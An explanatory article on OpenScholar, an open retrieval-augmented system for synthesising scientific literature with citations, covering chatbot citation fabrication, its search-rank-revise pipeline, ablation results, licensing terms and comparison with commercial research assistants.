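# OpenScholar as an open-source alternative to commercial AI research assistants

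## What OpenScholar is and why its release drew attention

OpenScholar is a computer system that answers questions about scientific research. It searches a collection of about 45 million papers and writes an answer, usually several hundred words long, that cites the papers behind it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, put a free demonstration online in November 2024 along with a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. *Nature* published the reviewed article on 4 February 2026. The team also released the code, the trained model and the searchable collection for anyone to download. Several companies sell assistants that do much the same work but keep most of those parts private.

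### Literature synthesis and the trouble with chatbots

Literature synthesis means answering a question that no single paper settles. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in the preprint *OpenScholar*, define the task rather strictly. The system has to identify the relevant papers, combine their findings and write a response in which each citation points to particular passages in a real paper, so a reader can check it. The team recruited doctoral students and more senior scientists to answer 108 such questions in their own fields, and each answer took 56 minutes on average to write. The literature also keeps growing, with over 4 million papers for 2024 according to *Open-source AI for science*, a note from WING, a computing research group in Singapore.

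A chatbot used as a research shortcut can produce hallucinated citations, which are references to papers that do not exist. Chatbots run on language models, programs trained on text that write by predicting the next piece of text. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, the numbers that training sets; OpenScholar's own model has 8 billion, which is small. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* describes how training gives each fragment of text a position in a mathematical space, where "dog" lies near "puppy" and far from "dinosaur", and how the model learns which sequences are likely. This process does not include looking up papers. References have a very regular form (surnames, year, title, journal), so a model can generate a likely-looking one as easily as a true one.

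Early tests found high rates of fabricated citations. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two versions of ChatGPT write short reviews on 42 topics, then searched for all 636 references. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Many of the invented references paired a real researcher's name with a fictitious title, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), and a reader who recognises the name may not check further. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that 13 librarians ran in August and September 2024, shortly before OpenScholar appeared. The librarians asked six chat tools, mostly in free versions, for medical articles on two topics. They could find no source for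 70% of ChatGPT's citations, 63% of Gemini's, 42% of Microsoft Copilot's and 27% of Claude's.

Asai and colleagues, the OpenScholar team, found that 78–90% of the papers cited by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, were fabricated. Most accounts of the project repeat this figure. The team gave GPT-4o no search tool, asked it for up-to-date literature in fields such as computer science and biomedicine, and checked whether the titles existed. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, researchers at Deakin University tested the same model on reviews of three psychiatric conditions, including depression. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 19.9% of the 176 citations were fabricated. The rate evidently depends heavily on the request, and the 78–90% figure describes one model under hard conditions. Even at the lower rate, about one reference in five is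 fabricated, so a careful user has to check them all.

Besides inventing references, chatbots without search can't report last month's results, because a language model's knowledge stops at the date when its makers collected the training text. They also have no source to show for a given claim, since the model generates its wording from its parameters and not from a stored passage. Even when such models named a real paper, the team found that its abstract mostly failed to support the statement, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026).

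### Searching first, writing second

OpenScholar's remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which the system first searches a collection of documents and then writes its answer from the passages found. The team did not invent it. Asai and colleagues put the basic version in one line:

$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D))$$

Here *x* is the question, *D* the collection of papers, and *R* the search component, which picks passages from *D*. The language model *G* takes the question and these passages and produces the answer *y* with its citations *C*, each tied to one of the passages. Adding new papers to *D* doesn't require retraining *G*, and the reader can open the passage behind a claim.

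Later tests of commercial chatbots give some idea of how much the search step matters. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched search off in three chatbots in March 2026 and asked for references on neurological intensive care. GPT-5.3 fabricated 27% of them outright, Grok-4 50% and DeepSeek-V3 8%. Around the same time, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, left web search available, asked about orthopaedics, and found that 7.13% of 2,736 references were fabricated. *Trust, truth and transparency* reports no fabricated references from five of nine systems, two of them Perplexity's. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies differ in topics and definitions, and Bernstein and colleagues did not record whether ChatGPT ran a search for each question.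 It is still plausible that search reduces fabrication. References that exist can also contain errors, and fewer than half of the references in the orthopaedic test were right in every detail.

OpenScholar needed more than a language model connected to a search engine. Lead author Akari Asai recalls in the University of Washington's February 2026 release that an early attempt paired a model with Google's search data. Its answers sometimes cited papers that weren't the most relevant, relied on a single paper, or used a blog post as a source. The team therefore built a collection of only scientific papers, trained search components on scientific text, and had the language model criticise and revise its own draft.

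The launch post, *Scientific literature synthesis with retrieval-augmented language models* (Asai, 2024), describes OpenScholar as grounded in real papers "by construction", but also warns that the system may still generate citations from its parameters and that these may be false. The demo shows such citations without a link, which gives readers at least a visible warning.

### Who built it, and what "open" means here

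Asai did the work as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and is now a research scientist at Ai2. The senior author, Hannaneh Hajishirzi, works at both. Their co-authors came from Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The launch post of 19 November 2024 described the system as a research prototype. Ai2 has since built successors, and the most recent is the agent in its post *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, of 1 December 2026.

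OpenScholar's versions use different language models to write answers. OpenScholar-8B uses an 8-billion-parameter model that the team made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. OpenScholar-GPT-4o keeps the same search and checking steps but uses OpenAI's proprietary model for the writing. Expert judges preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to human-written ones 70% of the time and OpenScholar-8B's 51% of the time, so the higher figure is for a version that can't run without a closed commercial product.

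The word "open" also has more than one meaning. A model has open weights if people can download its trained parameters, even if its makers disclose nothing about the training. To be open source under version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition, a system must also be free for anyone to use, study, modify and share, and its makers must supply the parameters, the code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay unpublished if its owner cannot share it. OECD's *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can release or withhold each component separately, and regards "open source AI" as an imprecise phrase. In 2024, Asai claimed that OpenScholar was, to the team's knowledge, the first open release of a complete pipeline for a scientific assistant, from data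 to training recipes to finished model. The *Nature* abstract, which Price (2026) reprints in *Journal Article*, repeats the claim in the words "We open-source all artefacts". Whether that is true depends on the licence of each part.

Hajishirzi says in the university's release that the OpenScholar demonstration drew far more queries than the team had expected. Times Higher Education reported that more than 30,000 people had sent it nearly 90,000 questions by the time of the *Nature* article. The system was also newsworthy because it was small and open, with reported citation accuracy on a par with human experts.

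Hallucinated citations had meanwhile spread into the literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in four large paper repositories. Some references always fail to match a known work because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they took the failure rate before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, a figure that extrapolates the months after August from the earlier trend. Peer review caught few of the hallucinated citations in a set of biology preprints, and 85.3% remained in the published versions.

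### The commercial assistants

The products changed in the fourteen months between the preprint and the *Nature* article. In May 2026, Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, described GPT-4o as a deprecated model that no one used any more and pointed out that the study had not tested the newer models or the companies' research tools. A buyer today chooses among roughly four kinds of product.

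General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on any subject and can now search the web before answering. Their makers keep the code and settings private, as Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* notes. Even with paid accounts, Bernstein and colleagues could not see which search provider ChatGPT used, how many results came back or how the system chose among them.

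Answer engines, the best known of which is Perplexity, search the web by default and return a short answer with links. Asai and colleagues included the paid version of Perplexity in their comparison. They found no programming interface for it at the time, so they collected its answers from the website with browser automation. They could not score its citations because the site did not show the passage behind each one.

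Deep research tools, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search in many steps and then write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compares these two companies' tools with eight models that have ordinary search. Google's tool cited 113 web addresses per question and OpenAI's cited 41, while the ordinary models cited 3 to 24. Of the addresses the deep research tools cited, 10.7% were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% for the other models. The rate was 13.3% for Google's tool but only 3.5% for OpenAI's. The study suggests that OpenAI's tool may cite only pages it has opened, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing its internal design.

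Specialist literature services work from scholarly papers. Elicit searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials and produces reports with a citation for each sentence, according to Elicit's *AI for research & decision-making*. Consensus answers questions from published research, and Undermind runs longer searches for papers on a topic. None of the three lets customers download its index or ranking model. There is little independent evidence of how well they perform. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects independent tests, reports that a higher share of Elicit's results are relevant than in full professional searches, but that Elicit misses more relevant papers and its results vary between repeated searches. The wiki traces Undermind's performance figures to a benchmark the company wrote.

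### Cost, reproducibility and access

According to Price, OpenScholar developer Hajishirzi told *Nature*'s podcast that running the system costs a fraction of what GPT-5 with deep research costs. On top of the cost per answer, anyone who wants to run the whole system privately has to pay to store and search an index of more than 200 million passages.

Closed services are weakest on reproducibility. Ettien and colleagues found that librarians who typed the same request into the same tool mostly received different citations, and a company can withdraw a model at any time, making earlier results impossible to reproduce. A downloaded model does not change, but OpenScholar, as the preprint describes it, also queries Semantic Scholar (Ai2's own paper search service) and a commercial web search engine while it works. Their results change from week to week, so keeping a copy of the model is not enough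 to reproduce an answer.

Mushtaq Bilal, a researcher at the literature-review company Silvi, thought OpenScholar could become one of the most popular apps for scientific searches if researchers could use it free of charge. But its collection holds only open-access papers, and Asai concedes that this can significantly weaken answers in fields where publishers charge for reading. Paywalls also limited other tools in a recent test. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, McGuire (2026) asked them to find the 102 articles behind a published review on a weather pattern. OpenAI's Codex found 42 articles without a university library's subscriptions and 82 with them, while Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79.

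## How OpenScholar turns a question into a cited answer

The quality of an OpenScholar answer depends heavily on its search, which has to pick about ten short passages out of roughly 234 million before the language model writes anything. The steps that Asai and colleagues describe in the preprint fill in and extend the basic formula:

$$y, C = G(x, R(x, D))$$

In the team's tests of OpenScholar-8B, a computer scientist asked for papers on synthetic data generation (having a program write training examples for other programs), "especially those that generate hard reasoning problems". This question is *x*. The search and ranking steps, *R*, select a short list of passages, *P*, from *D*, the searchable collection that the team calls a datastore. The language model *G* then uses those passages to write the answer *y* with its citations *C*. The preprint includes this question and its answer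 but not the output of the steps in between, so any search terms or criticisms given for this example have to be guesses.

### Searching three sources

The 45 million papers in the datastore date from before November 2024. The team split each paper into 250-word blocks and put the paper's title at the start of each, so that a passage from the middle of a methods section still gives some indication of its subject. Because they split by word count, regardless of sentences or sections, a block can end halfway through an argument.

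To search this many passages quickly, OpenScholar uses a retriever, a small model of 110 million parameters that converts a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings, even if they share few words. The team computed the embeddings of all the passages in advance, so when the question about synthetic data comes in, the retriever only has to convert the question. The system then looks up the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

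General-purpose retrievers often do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the team trained an existing one, Contriever, for another 500,000 steps on a mixture of scientific papers, news and mathematical text. The training, which needs no human labels, pulls together the embeddings of extracts from the same document and pushes apart those from different documents. The papers in this mixture came from an older edition of the datastore that ends in January 2023, but the retriever still returned many papers from 2023 and 2024 when the team switched to the newer edition. This supports the idea that the collection can grow without retraining the retriever, although the published comparison shows only the papers' years, not how relevant they were to the questions.

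OpenScholar also queries two sources over the internet that the formula leaves out. The first is the programming interface (API) of Semantic Scholar. It doesn't handle long questions well, so the language model first turns the question into keywords, in this case perhaps "synthetic data" and "mathematical reasoning". OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited papers for each set of keywords and adds their abstracts to the pool. The second source is the search API of You.com, a commercial web search company. It receives the original question, searches only academic sites such as arXiv and PubMed, and returns ten results. OpenScholar adds the full text of the open-access papers and the abstracts of the rest.

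The live searches may matter more than their modest share of the pool suggests. The team ran its tests with the older datastore, which ends in January 2023, but one OpenScholar-8B answer in the preprint's appendix cites a paper from 2024. That paper presumably came through Semantic Scholar or You.com.

### Ranking the candidates

The search returns roughly a hundred to a thousand passages, many of them unhelpful. The retriever converts the question and each passage separately, so it can't compare them in detail. It might, for instance, match a passage about synthetic images for training vision software to the example question because both concern synthetic data, even if the passage doesn't discuss hard reasoning problems. Passing every passage to the language model would be slow, and irrelevant text tends to make answers worse.

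OpenScholar therefore uses a second model, the reranker, which processes the question and one candidate passage together and gives the pair a relevance score. This is more accurate but requires a separate run for every pair, which is impractical for 234 million passages but works for a few hundred.

The team built the reranker from an existing model, bge-reranker-large. They generated questions from random abstracts, retrieved ten passages for each question, and had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate each passage's relevance from 1 to 5. Passages rated 4 or 5 became positive training examples, those rated 1 or 2 became negative ones, and the team discarded those rated 3. No scientist rated the passages, so the reranker learned to predict relevance as Llama rated it.

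The preprint gives the reranker's size as 340 million parameters, which seems to be a mistake. OpenSciLM's download page, *OpenScholar_Reranker*, lists a 2.24-gigabyte file, which works out to about 560 million parameters at the usual four bytes each. The same calculation for the retriever, whose OpenScholar page lists a 436-megabyte file, gives 109 million, which matches the preprint. The discrepancy has little practical effect because both models are far smaller than the one that writes the answer.

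OpenScholar then adjusts the ranking by keeping at most three passages from any one paper and adding a bonus for papers with many citations. The limit guards against the reliance on a single source that Asai had seen in the early Google-based attempt. The bonus should help well-known work surface, but it puts new papers at a disadvantage, and the Semantic Scholar results are already sorted by citation count.

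The expert judges noticed that some sources were old. When asked for recent experiments on the Casimir force, a tiny quantum attraction between surfaces, OpenScholar-GPT-4o cited several articles from 2006 to 2012, and the judge called its list too outdated. The citation bonus and the old datastore that the team used for testing may have contributed.

OpenScholar can also leave out well-known papers. In an example from Asai, an answer about robot planning omitted the paper that first identified the main bottleneck. OpenScholar sometimes cites a paper that merely mentions a method instead of the one that introduced it. Searching by passage is prone to this error because a later paper may describe the method in words closer to the question than the original does.

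For questions that need several papers, OpenScholar passes the ten best passages to the next step. These total about 2,500 words and come from at least four papers, because each paper can supply at most three passages.

### Drafting and revising

The language model now receives the question and the ten passages and writes a first draft, *y*₀, with markers that link its statements to particular passages. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation stops here, but Asai and colleagues found that such drafts can contain claims the passages don't support and can be incomplete because the first search missed something.

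The same model therefore writes up to three sentences of feedback on its draft. Each sentence proposes one improvement, such as better organisation, fuller coverage or additional information. For the example question, the feedback might be that the draft covers only mathematics and should include other kinds of reasoning. When content is missing, as it is here, the model also writes a new search query. OpenScholar runs the query through the search and ranking steps and adds the passages it finds to the earlier ones.

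The model then works through the feedback one sentence at a time. Written as a formula, revision number *k* is

$$y_k = G(x, P_k, y_{k-1}, f_k)$$

where *f*ₖ is the feedback sentence, *y*ₖ₋₁ the previous version of the answer, and *P*ₖ all the passages collected so far. With three sentences of feedback, the final text is *y*₃.

The model writes all its feedback on the first draft and doesn't reassess the text after each revision. The team considered having it do so, but found that this would take longer and that the first round of comments usually covered different aspects of the answer anyway. Turner's post on Rogue Scholar (2026) describes a cycle that continues until the output meets certain quality thresholds, but the preprint describes no such threshold. The process ends when the model has worked through its list of feedback, whether or not the answer is good.

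The preprint prints five numbered entries from the answer to the example question. They cover a method for multi-step question answering, a set of synthetic images for teaching models about visual concepts, a system called MathGenie that generates mathematics problems, a method for commonsense reasoning, and MathGenie again. The model can revise an answer up to three times, but the duplicate remained. The two MathGenie entries cite four different passages from the MathGenie paper. The limit is three, so the fourth probably came from a second search.

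The judge still preferred this answer to a human expert's, because the expert had discussed only two or three papers. OpenScholar-8B scored 4 out of 5 for coverage, and the expert scored 2.

### Checking the citations

In the last step, the language model checks the finished text for scientific claims that need a citation but lack one. For each claim, it searches the passages already retrieved for a suitable source and inserts a reference to it.

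The check only adds citations, so a claim that no passage supports stays in the answer uncited. Asai lists unsupported statements among the system's known faults. The model may therefore have written an uncited sentence from memory, even if the rest of the answer has many citations.

A sentence with a citation can also be doubtful, because the same model writes and checks the text. In another example from the appendix, OpenScholar-GPT-4o wrote that alginate microcapsules 100 to 200 micrometres wide could get past the blood–brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. It cited a paper on delivering gene products to the brains of rodents. The human expert's answer to the same question gave 10 to 100 nanometres as the most effective size for particles that carry drugs to the brain, which is at least a thousand times smaller. Here too the judge preferred OpenScholar's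 answer, as more relevant to the question. Anyone planning an experiment would have to read the cited paper to find out how the capsules got into the brain.

OpenScholar runs its language model up to six times per answer (for a draft, feedback, three revisions and a check), not counting keyword generation. On the 108 questions with expert answers, OpenScholar-8B averaged 0.9 minutes and 579 words per answer.

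### Training the 8-billion-parameter model

The team wanted its own small model to write answers without a proprietary service. But it lacked examples to train the model on, because most existing training sets for scientific text deal with one paper at a time.

The team solved this by having a larger open-weight model, Llama 3.1 70B, produce the examples. Asai and colleagues picked 10,000 papers published after 2017 from a sample of a million abstracts. The model used these papers' abstracts to write questions that a literature review might address, then answered them with the full OpenScholar process. The team kept the first drafts and the feedback as well as the final answers.

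Two filters removed weak examples. First, Llama 3.1 70B compared the first draft with the final answer and kept the better one. It chose the first draft about 20% of the time, usually because the revisions had overedited the text or made it repetitive. The model then graded the chosen answer out of five for organisation and for factual and citation accuracy, and the team discarded anything below 4.5 on either. The same model wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, so the filters are more likely to catch clumsy or repetitive writing than a factual error the model tends to make.

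The small model learned from this material to answer questions, write feedback on drafts, and revise drafts in response to feedback. The team added other scientific exercises and general instruction-following data, for a total of 130,135 examples, about half of them from science. They trained Llama 3.1 8B for two passes through the data. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's summary of the work by Asai and colleagues, the training ran on eight A100 graphics processors, a modest amount of hardware for a university laboratory. The summary also lists a final training set of "13K" examples, about a tenth of the preprint's number, without explaining the difference.

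The training was partly meant to make the revision loop less necessary. A model that learns from answers already revised several times may produce something close to the revised version on its first attempt.

### Which parts make the difference

To find out how much each part contributes, the team ran tests called ablations, removing one part at a time and rerunning the system on the benchmark's 100 computer science questions. The scores come from the preprint and run from 0 to 100. Correctness measures how well an answer matches a rubric, most of it written by experts for that question, and citation F1 measures how well claims and citations support each other.

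| System tested | Correctness, OpenScholar-8B | Citation F1, OpenScholar-8B | Correctness, OpenScholar-GPT-4o | Citation F1, OpenScholar-GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Without reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Without the special training | 49.4 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Without self-feedback | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Without the citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |

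Reranking matters most by a wide margin. Without it, OpenScholar-8B loses about two fifths of its citation score, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o loses a similar share. This makes sense because a model that receives poor passages has nothing suitable to cite.

The special training has a smaller effect than the process around the model. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.1 when the team gave it the retrieved passages and let it answer in one step, and 42.3 when it ran in the OpenScholar system. Training the model for the task raised the score to 47.9. Training also helped the model handle more text. The ordinary model got worse with more than ten passages, and its citation F1 fell as low as 10, although in theory it can accept far longer inputs. The trained model performed well with up to 20 passages.

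Surprisingly, removing self-feedback from OpenScholar-8B lowers correctness by 0.2 points and raises citation F1 by 2.3. The preprint gives no margins of error, and its main results list a correctness score of 51.1 for the complete system, the same score the ablation lists for the system without feedback. The 0.2-point difference is therefore not evidence of a real effect, and the 2.3-point difference, measured on 100 questions, may also be due to chance.

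This has at least two possible explanations. The training may have worked as intended, so that the first draft already has most of the qualities that revision would add, or a model of this size may not be good at acting on criticism. OpenScholar-GPT-4o, which had no special training, loses 8.5 points of citation F1 without the feedback step, and the team found that GPT-4o made better use of feedback. Running the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with and without feedback would help separate the two explanations, but the preprint doesn't report such a test. Someone who runs OpenScholar-8B on their own computers could reasonably try leaving out the feedback step, since it accounts for up to four of the six runs.

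These results fit poorly with how *Nature* presented the system. Its press release, on Nature Asia, notes that other systems also use retrieval-augmented generation and says that OpenScholar combines it with a specialised datastore and a self-assessment mechanism. In the preprint's tests, self-assessment adds little when the team's own model answers questions, although it helped create the training data. The reranker, which improves the citations most, is a small model that other developers could use in their own systems.

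The ablations don't show how much the datastore contributes, because the team never tested OpenScholar with passages from only Semantic Scholar and You.com, or from only the datastore. The datastore is the largest part of the release and the hardest to run, so anyone deciding whether to host it would want to know how much worse the answers get without it.

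## What was released and on what terms

Anyone can download nearly every part of OpenScholar for free, including the datastore, but the terms of use vary by part. The code has a standard open-source licence, while the model that generates the answers has a licence from Meta that prohibits some uses.

### The parts and where to find them

In the preprint, Asai and colleagues link to the code, models, data and evaluation material. The code is on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and the large files are on Hugging Face, a similar site for models and datasets.

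| Part | Location | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for searching, answering and training | GitHub | Apache 2.0 | Public in early 2026 |
| Retriever | Hugging Face | Apache 2.0 | Online in July 2026, unchanged since November 2024 |
| Reranker | Hugging Face | Separate terms | Online in July 2026, unchanged since November 2024 |
| OpenScholar-8B weights | Hugging Face | Meta's Llama 3.1 licence | Online in July 2026, last changed in July 2025 |
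| Training data for OpenScholar-8B | Hugging Face | Separate terms, plus Meta's conditions on Llama output | Public in 2026 |
| Datastore and index, in two editions | Hugging Face | ODC-By for the underlying paper collection | Public in 2026 |
| ScholarQABench, the team's test questions | GitHub | Separate terms | Computer science part has a successor |
| Expert-evaluation tools and results | GitHub | Separate terms | Linked from Ai2's launch post of November 2024 |
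| 50,000 questions from users of the demo | Hugging Face | CC BY 4.0 | Not part of the original release |
| Public demo | Ai2's website | Free to use | Linked from Ai2's post of February 2026 |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell software, provided they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence on the main code repository doesn't cover files the team published elsewhere. Where the table lists separate terms, anyone planning to redistribute the material should check the licence on the material's own page. ScholarQABench needs particular care because it includes three older datasets from other research groups.

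According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the model files, index and data are all public and free to use. They show little sign of continued work, though. In July 2026, the OpenSciLM page on Hugging Face showed no changes to the retriever or reranker since launch day. This helps anyone repeating an old result, but new users may not get bug fixes. The same page listed 529 recent downloads of the language model and 135 of the retriever. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, but the gap suggests that many people try the model without setting up the search it was trained to work with.

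The team's Hugging Face account is now called OpenSciLM. In January 2025 it was still called OpenScholar, and the early installation instructions use that name.

The demo is a poor guide to how a self-hosted copy will perform, because it covers fewer papers and uses a different search component. Price (2024) noted in *Research Tools (Prototype)* that at launch the demo covered only open-access papers in computer science. By April 2025, Ai2 said it covered more than 8 million papers, far fewer than the 45 million in the downloadable datastore. In the instructions that accompany the code, Asai and colleagues call the demo's search component a "sparse-dense" retriever, meaning that it combines word matching with the comparison of embeddings. They planned to offer it through Semantic Scholar's API, and Ai2 did later make its index of full-text passages available there. Users of the API do not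 have to host an index, but they depend on a service that Ai2 can change or withdraw.

*Literature Synthesis Queries* adds user questions, each listed with its subject and purpose, such as understanding the literature or finding a particular paper. Its CC BY 4.0 licence allows any use with credit, so a competitor could use the questions to test or improve its own product.

### The licence on the language model

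OpenScholar-8B was online for months with the wrong licence. In March 2025 its download page, the University of Washington and Ai2's *Model Card for Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B*, listed Apache 2.0, but the team had built the model from Llama 3.1 8B, and Meta's licence also applies to modified versions. In *License incompatibility*, Hugging Face user qiuqiu666 pointed out that developers can't replace the Llama licence's terms with more permissive ones. Asai replied that she had selected the wrong licence by accident when uploading the model and had updated it.

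The correction seems to have been incomplete. In March 2026 the University of Washington and Ai2 still stated twice in their description that the model was under Apache 2.0. A company that relied on this could overlook Meta's conditions, which the team could not waive.

The licence on Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page lets anyone who accepts it use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide for free. Anyone who redistributes the model, or offers a product or service that contains it, must supply a copy of the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". A copyright notice must also stay with the files. Any modified model that is distributed must have a name beginning with "Llama", which is why OpenScholar-8B's full name is Llama-3.1_OpenScholar-8B.

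The licence also excludes some users and uses. A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. An attached policy bars everyone from using the model for military purposes, for "nuclear industries or applications", for operating critical infrastructure, or for practising medicine or law without a licence. It also forbids presenting the model's output as human-written, so a researcher who pasted an OpenScholar-8B summary into a paper as their own work would arguably breach it. Meta can end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model.

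### The paper collection and the training data

The datastore comes from peS2o, a dataset of open-access papers cleaned and formatted for training language models. *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* (Soldaini and Lo, 2023) describes a collection of about 40 million papers, and the third version has 45 million. Ai2's *peS2o* page lists all three versions under the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute a database, including for profit, if they credit the source.

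ODC-By covers the collection as a database and doesn't change the copyright in each paper. "Open access" only guarantees that people can read a paper for free, so a company that hosts the datastore can't assume it may republish long extracts. The Common Pile, a set of texts for training language models, avoids much of this problem by being more selective. According to The Decoder, it accepts only material under fully open licences and excludes anything limited to non-commercial use. Its developers admit that some texts may still be labelled with the wrong licence.

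Meta's licence also affects the training data, because Llama 3.1 70B generated the synthetic questions and answers in it, and the licence covers models trained on Llama's output as well as modified copies of Llama. If a university trained an unrelated model on OpenScholar's published examples and released it, that model's name would also have to start with "Llama". It is less clear whether this requirement binds someone who has only downloaded the examples and never accepted Meta's licence.

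The two search models also derive from other models, so anyone planning to sell a product that contains them should check the licences of Contriever, bge-reranker-large and Llama 3 70B too, especially since the team made a licensing mistake with the largest model in the release.

### What different organisations may do

A university can run and modify the whole system for teaching and most research. Meta's policy leaves some uses in doubt. For example, its ban on nuclear applications is broad enough that a nuclear engineering department should get legal advice before using the system to summarize research on waste storage, even though that use isn't dangerous.

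A company can also run and modify the system and charge customers for the result. If it uses OpenScholar-8B only internally, it doesn't have to display "Built with Llama" or supply the licence, because those requirements apply only to companies that distribute the model or make it available to others. The 700-million-user limit affects very few firms. It is based only on user numbers in the month before the release, so a start-up doesn't lose its rights by growing.

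A public body has the same permissions, but its lawyers may object to other clauses. The licence gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction. It also requires users to protect Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model, an open-ended liability that a government agency might be unable to accept. The use policy would also restrict a defence ministry or the operator of a power grid. The Llama 3.1 licence does not exclude European bodies, and it names Meta's Irish company as the licensor for the region. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* warns that newer Llama licences do exclude people in the European Union.

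An organisation that can't accept Meta's terms could still use the rest of OpenScholar, because the code can work with other language models, including ones with fewer restrictions. Those models would lack OpenScholar-8B's special training.

### Testing the release against the Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition of open-source AI sets the same requirements for a whole system as for a single model or set of parameters, so each part of OpenScholar can be tested against it separately.

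The code largely meets the definition. It is released under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved licence, and the repository includes programs for searching, answering and training. The definition also requires the code used to process and filter the training data. The early instructions list a folder for training the model on data the team had already processed, but none for generating the synthetic examples or discarding the weak ones. The preprint explains both steps, so a skilled programmer could recreate the missing code, though small differences in the prompts might produce different data.

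OpenScholar comes close to passing on the data that the team added to Llama. The examples are public, and the model card lists two existing datasets in the mixture, Tulu 3 and SciRIFF. However, someone trying to build an equivalent model would have to resolve two discrepancies. The reported sizes of the training set differ tenfold without explanation. The preprint also lists the starting model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, while the model card lists plain Llama 3.1 8B.

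OpenScholar-8B's parameters are not open source because an open-source licence must allow use for any purpose, and Meta's licence prohibits some. OSI argues that its new AI definition isn't needed to reach this conclusion, because the Llama 3 licences already break its older rules for software by discriminating against certain users and fields of work.

The parameters would fail the definition even under a better licence, because Meta hasn't disclosed Llama's pretraining data in enough detail. Meta describes it as about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from publicly available sources, with a cut-off in December 2023. The definition requires a complete description of the data and a list of every public source, with directions for obtaining it. Developers may withhold data they can't legally share, such as medical records, but they must still explain what it contains and how they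 collected and filtered it.

The OpenScholar team published what it added itself. But the definition covers all the data and code behind a model's parameters, and most of OpenScholar-8B's language ability comes from data that Meta keeps secret. More open models existed at the time. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), lists five model families that passed a trial of the definition, including OLMo, which Ai2 itself developed. Llama 2 failed the trial. OSI cautions that these results are not certifications and that it doesn't review individual systems. Building on OLMo would have removed the main obstacle to meeting the definition, although the answers might have been worse.

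The definition covers the live searches less fully. OpenScholar's code for contacting Semantic Scholar and You.com is open, but the two services choose and rank results on their own computers, and users need an access key for each. Users can leave out the web search or work from passages they have already retrieved. A version that relied only on the local datastore would avoid the problem, but it would differ from the full pipeline that the team describes. OpenScholar-GPT-4o is much further from meeting the definition, since OpenAI has released neither its parameters nor its training data.

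The team's claim in the *Nature* abstract that it open-sourced all its artefacts fairly describes how much it published. By OSI's standard, though, OpenScholar-8B is an open-weights model with unusually good documentation of its final training stage.

### What commercial tools disclose

Commercial services publish much less. Elicit states the size of its collection but keeps its index and ranking model private. OpenAI and Google show users the sources their deep research tools cite, but outsiders have to infer from finished reports how the tools select them.

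Access to OpenScholar's components is most useful when an answer omits an important paper. A user with technical skills can check whether the paper is in the datastore, whether the retriever found it, and whether the reranker placed it too low. Each problem has a different fix, such as adding the paper or changing the ranking bonus for citations. A customer of a closed service can rephrase the question or report the omission to the company, but can't find out which step failed.

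The OpenScholar team wrote much of its own benchmark, as Undermind did for its performance figures. Developers who write their own tests may favour questions that suit their system. Publishing the questions and scoring rules lets others look for this bias, though it doesn't remove it. Ai2 has since developed the computer science questions into a new test, ScholarQA-CS2, part of its AstaBench collection.

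PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, falls between the open and closed systems. Its developer, FutureHouse, publishes the code, but without a collection of papers. Ecosyste.ms' *paper qa* record shows an Apache 2.0 licence and a code change on 27 February 2026, after OpenScholar's model files had stopped changing. In the example from the *PaperQA2* instructions, users supply a folder of PDFs, and the software looks up details such as citation counts and retractions, builds a searchable index and has a language model answer the question.

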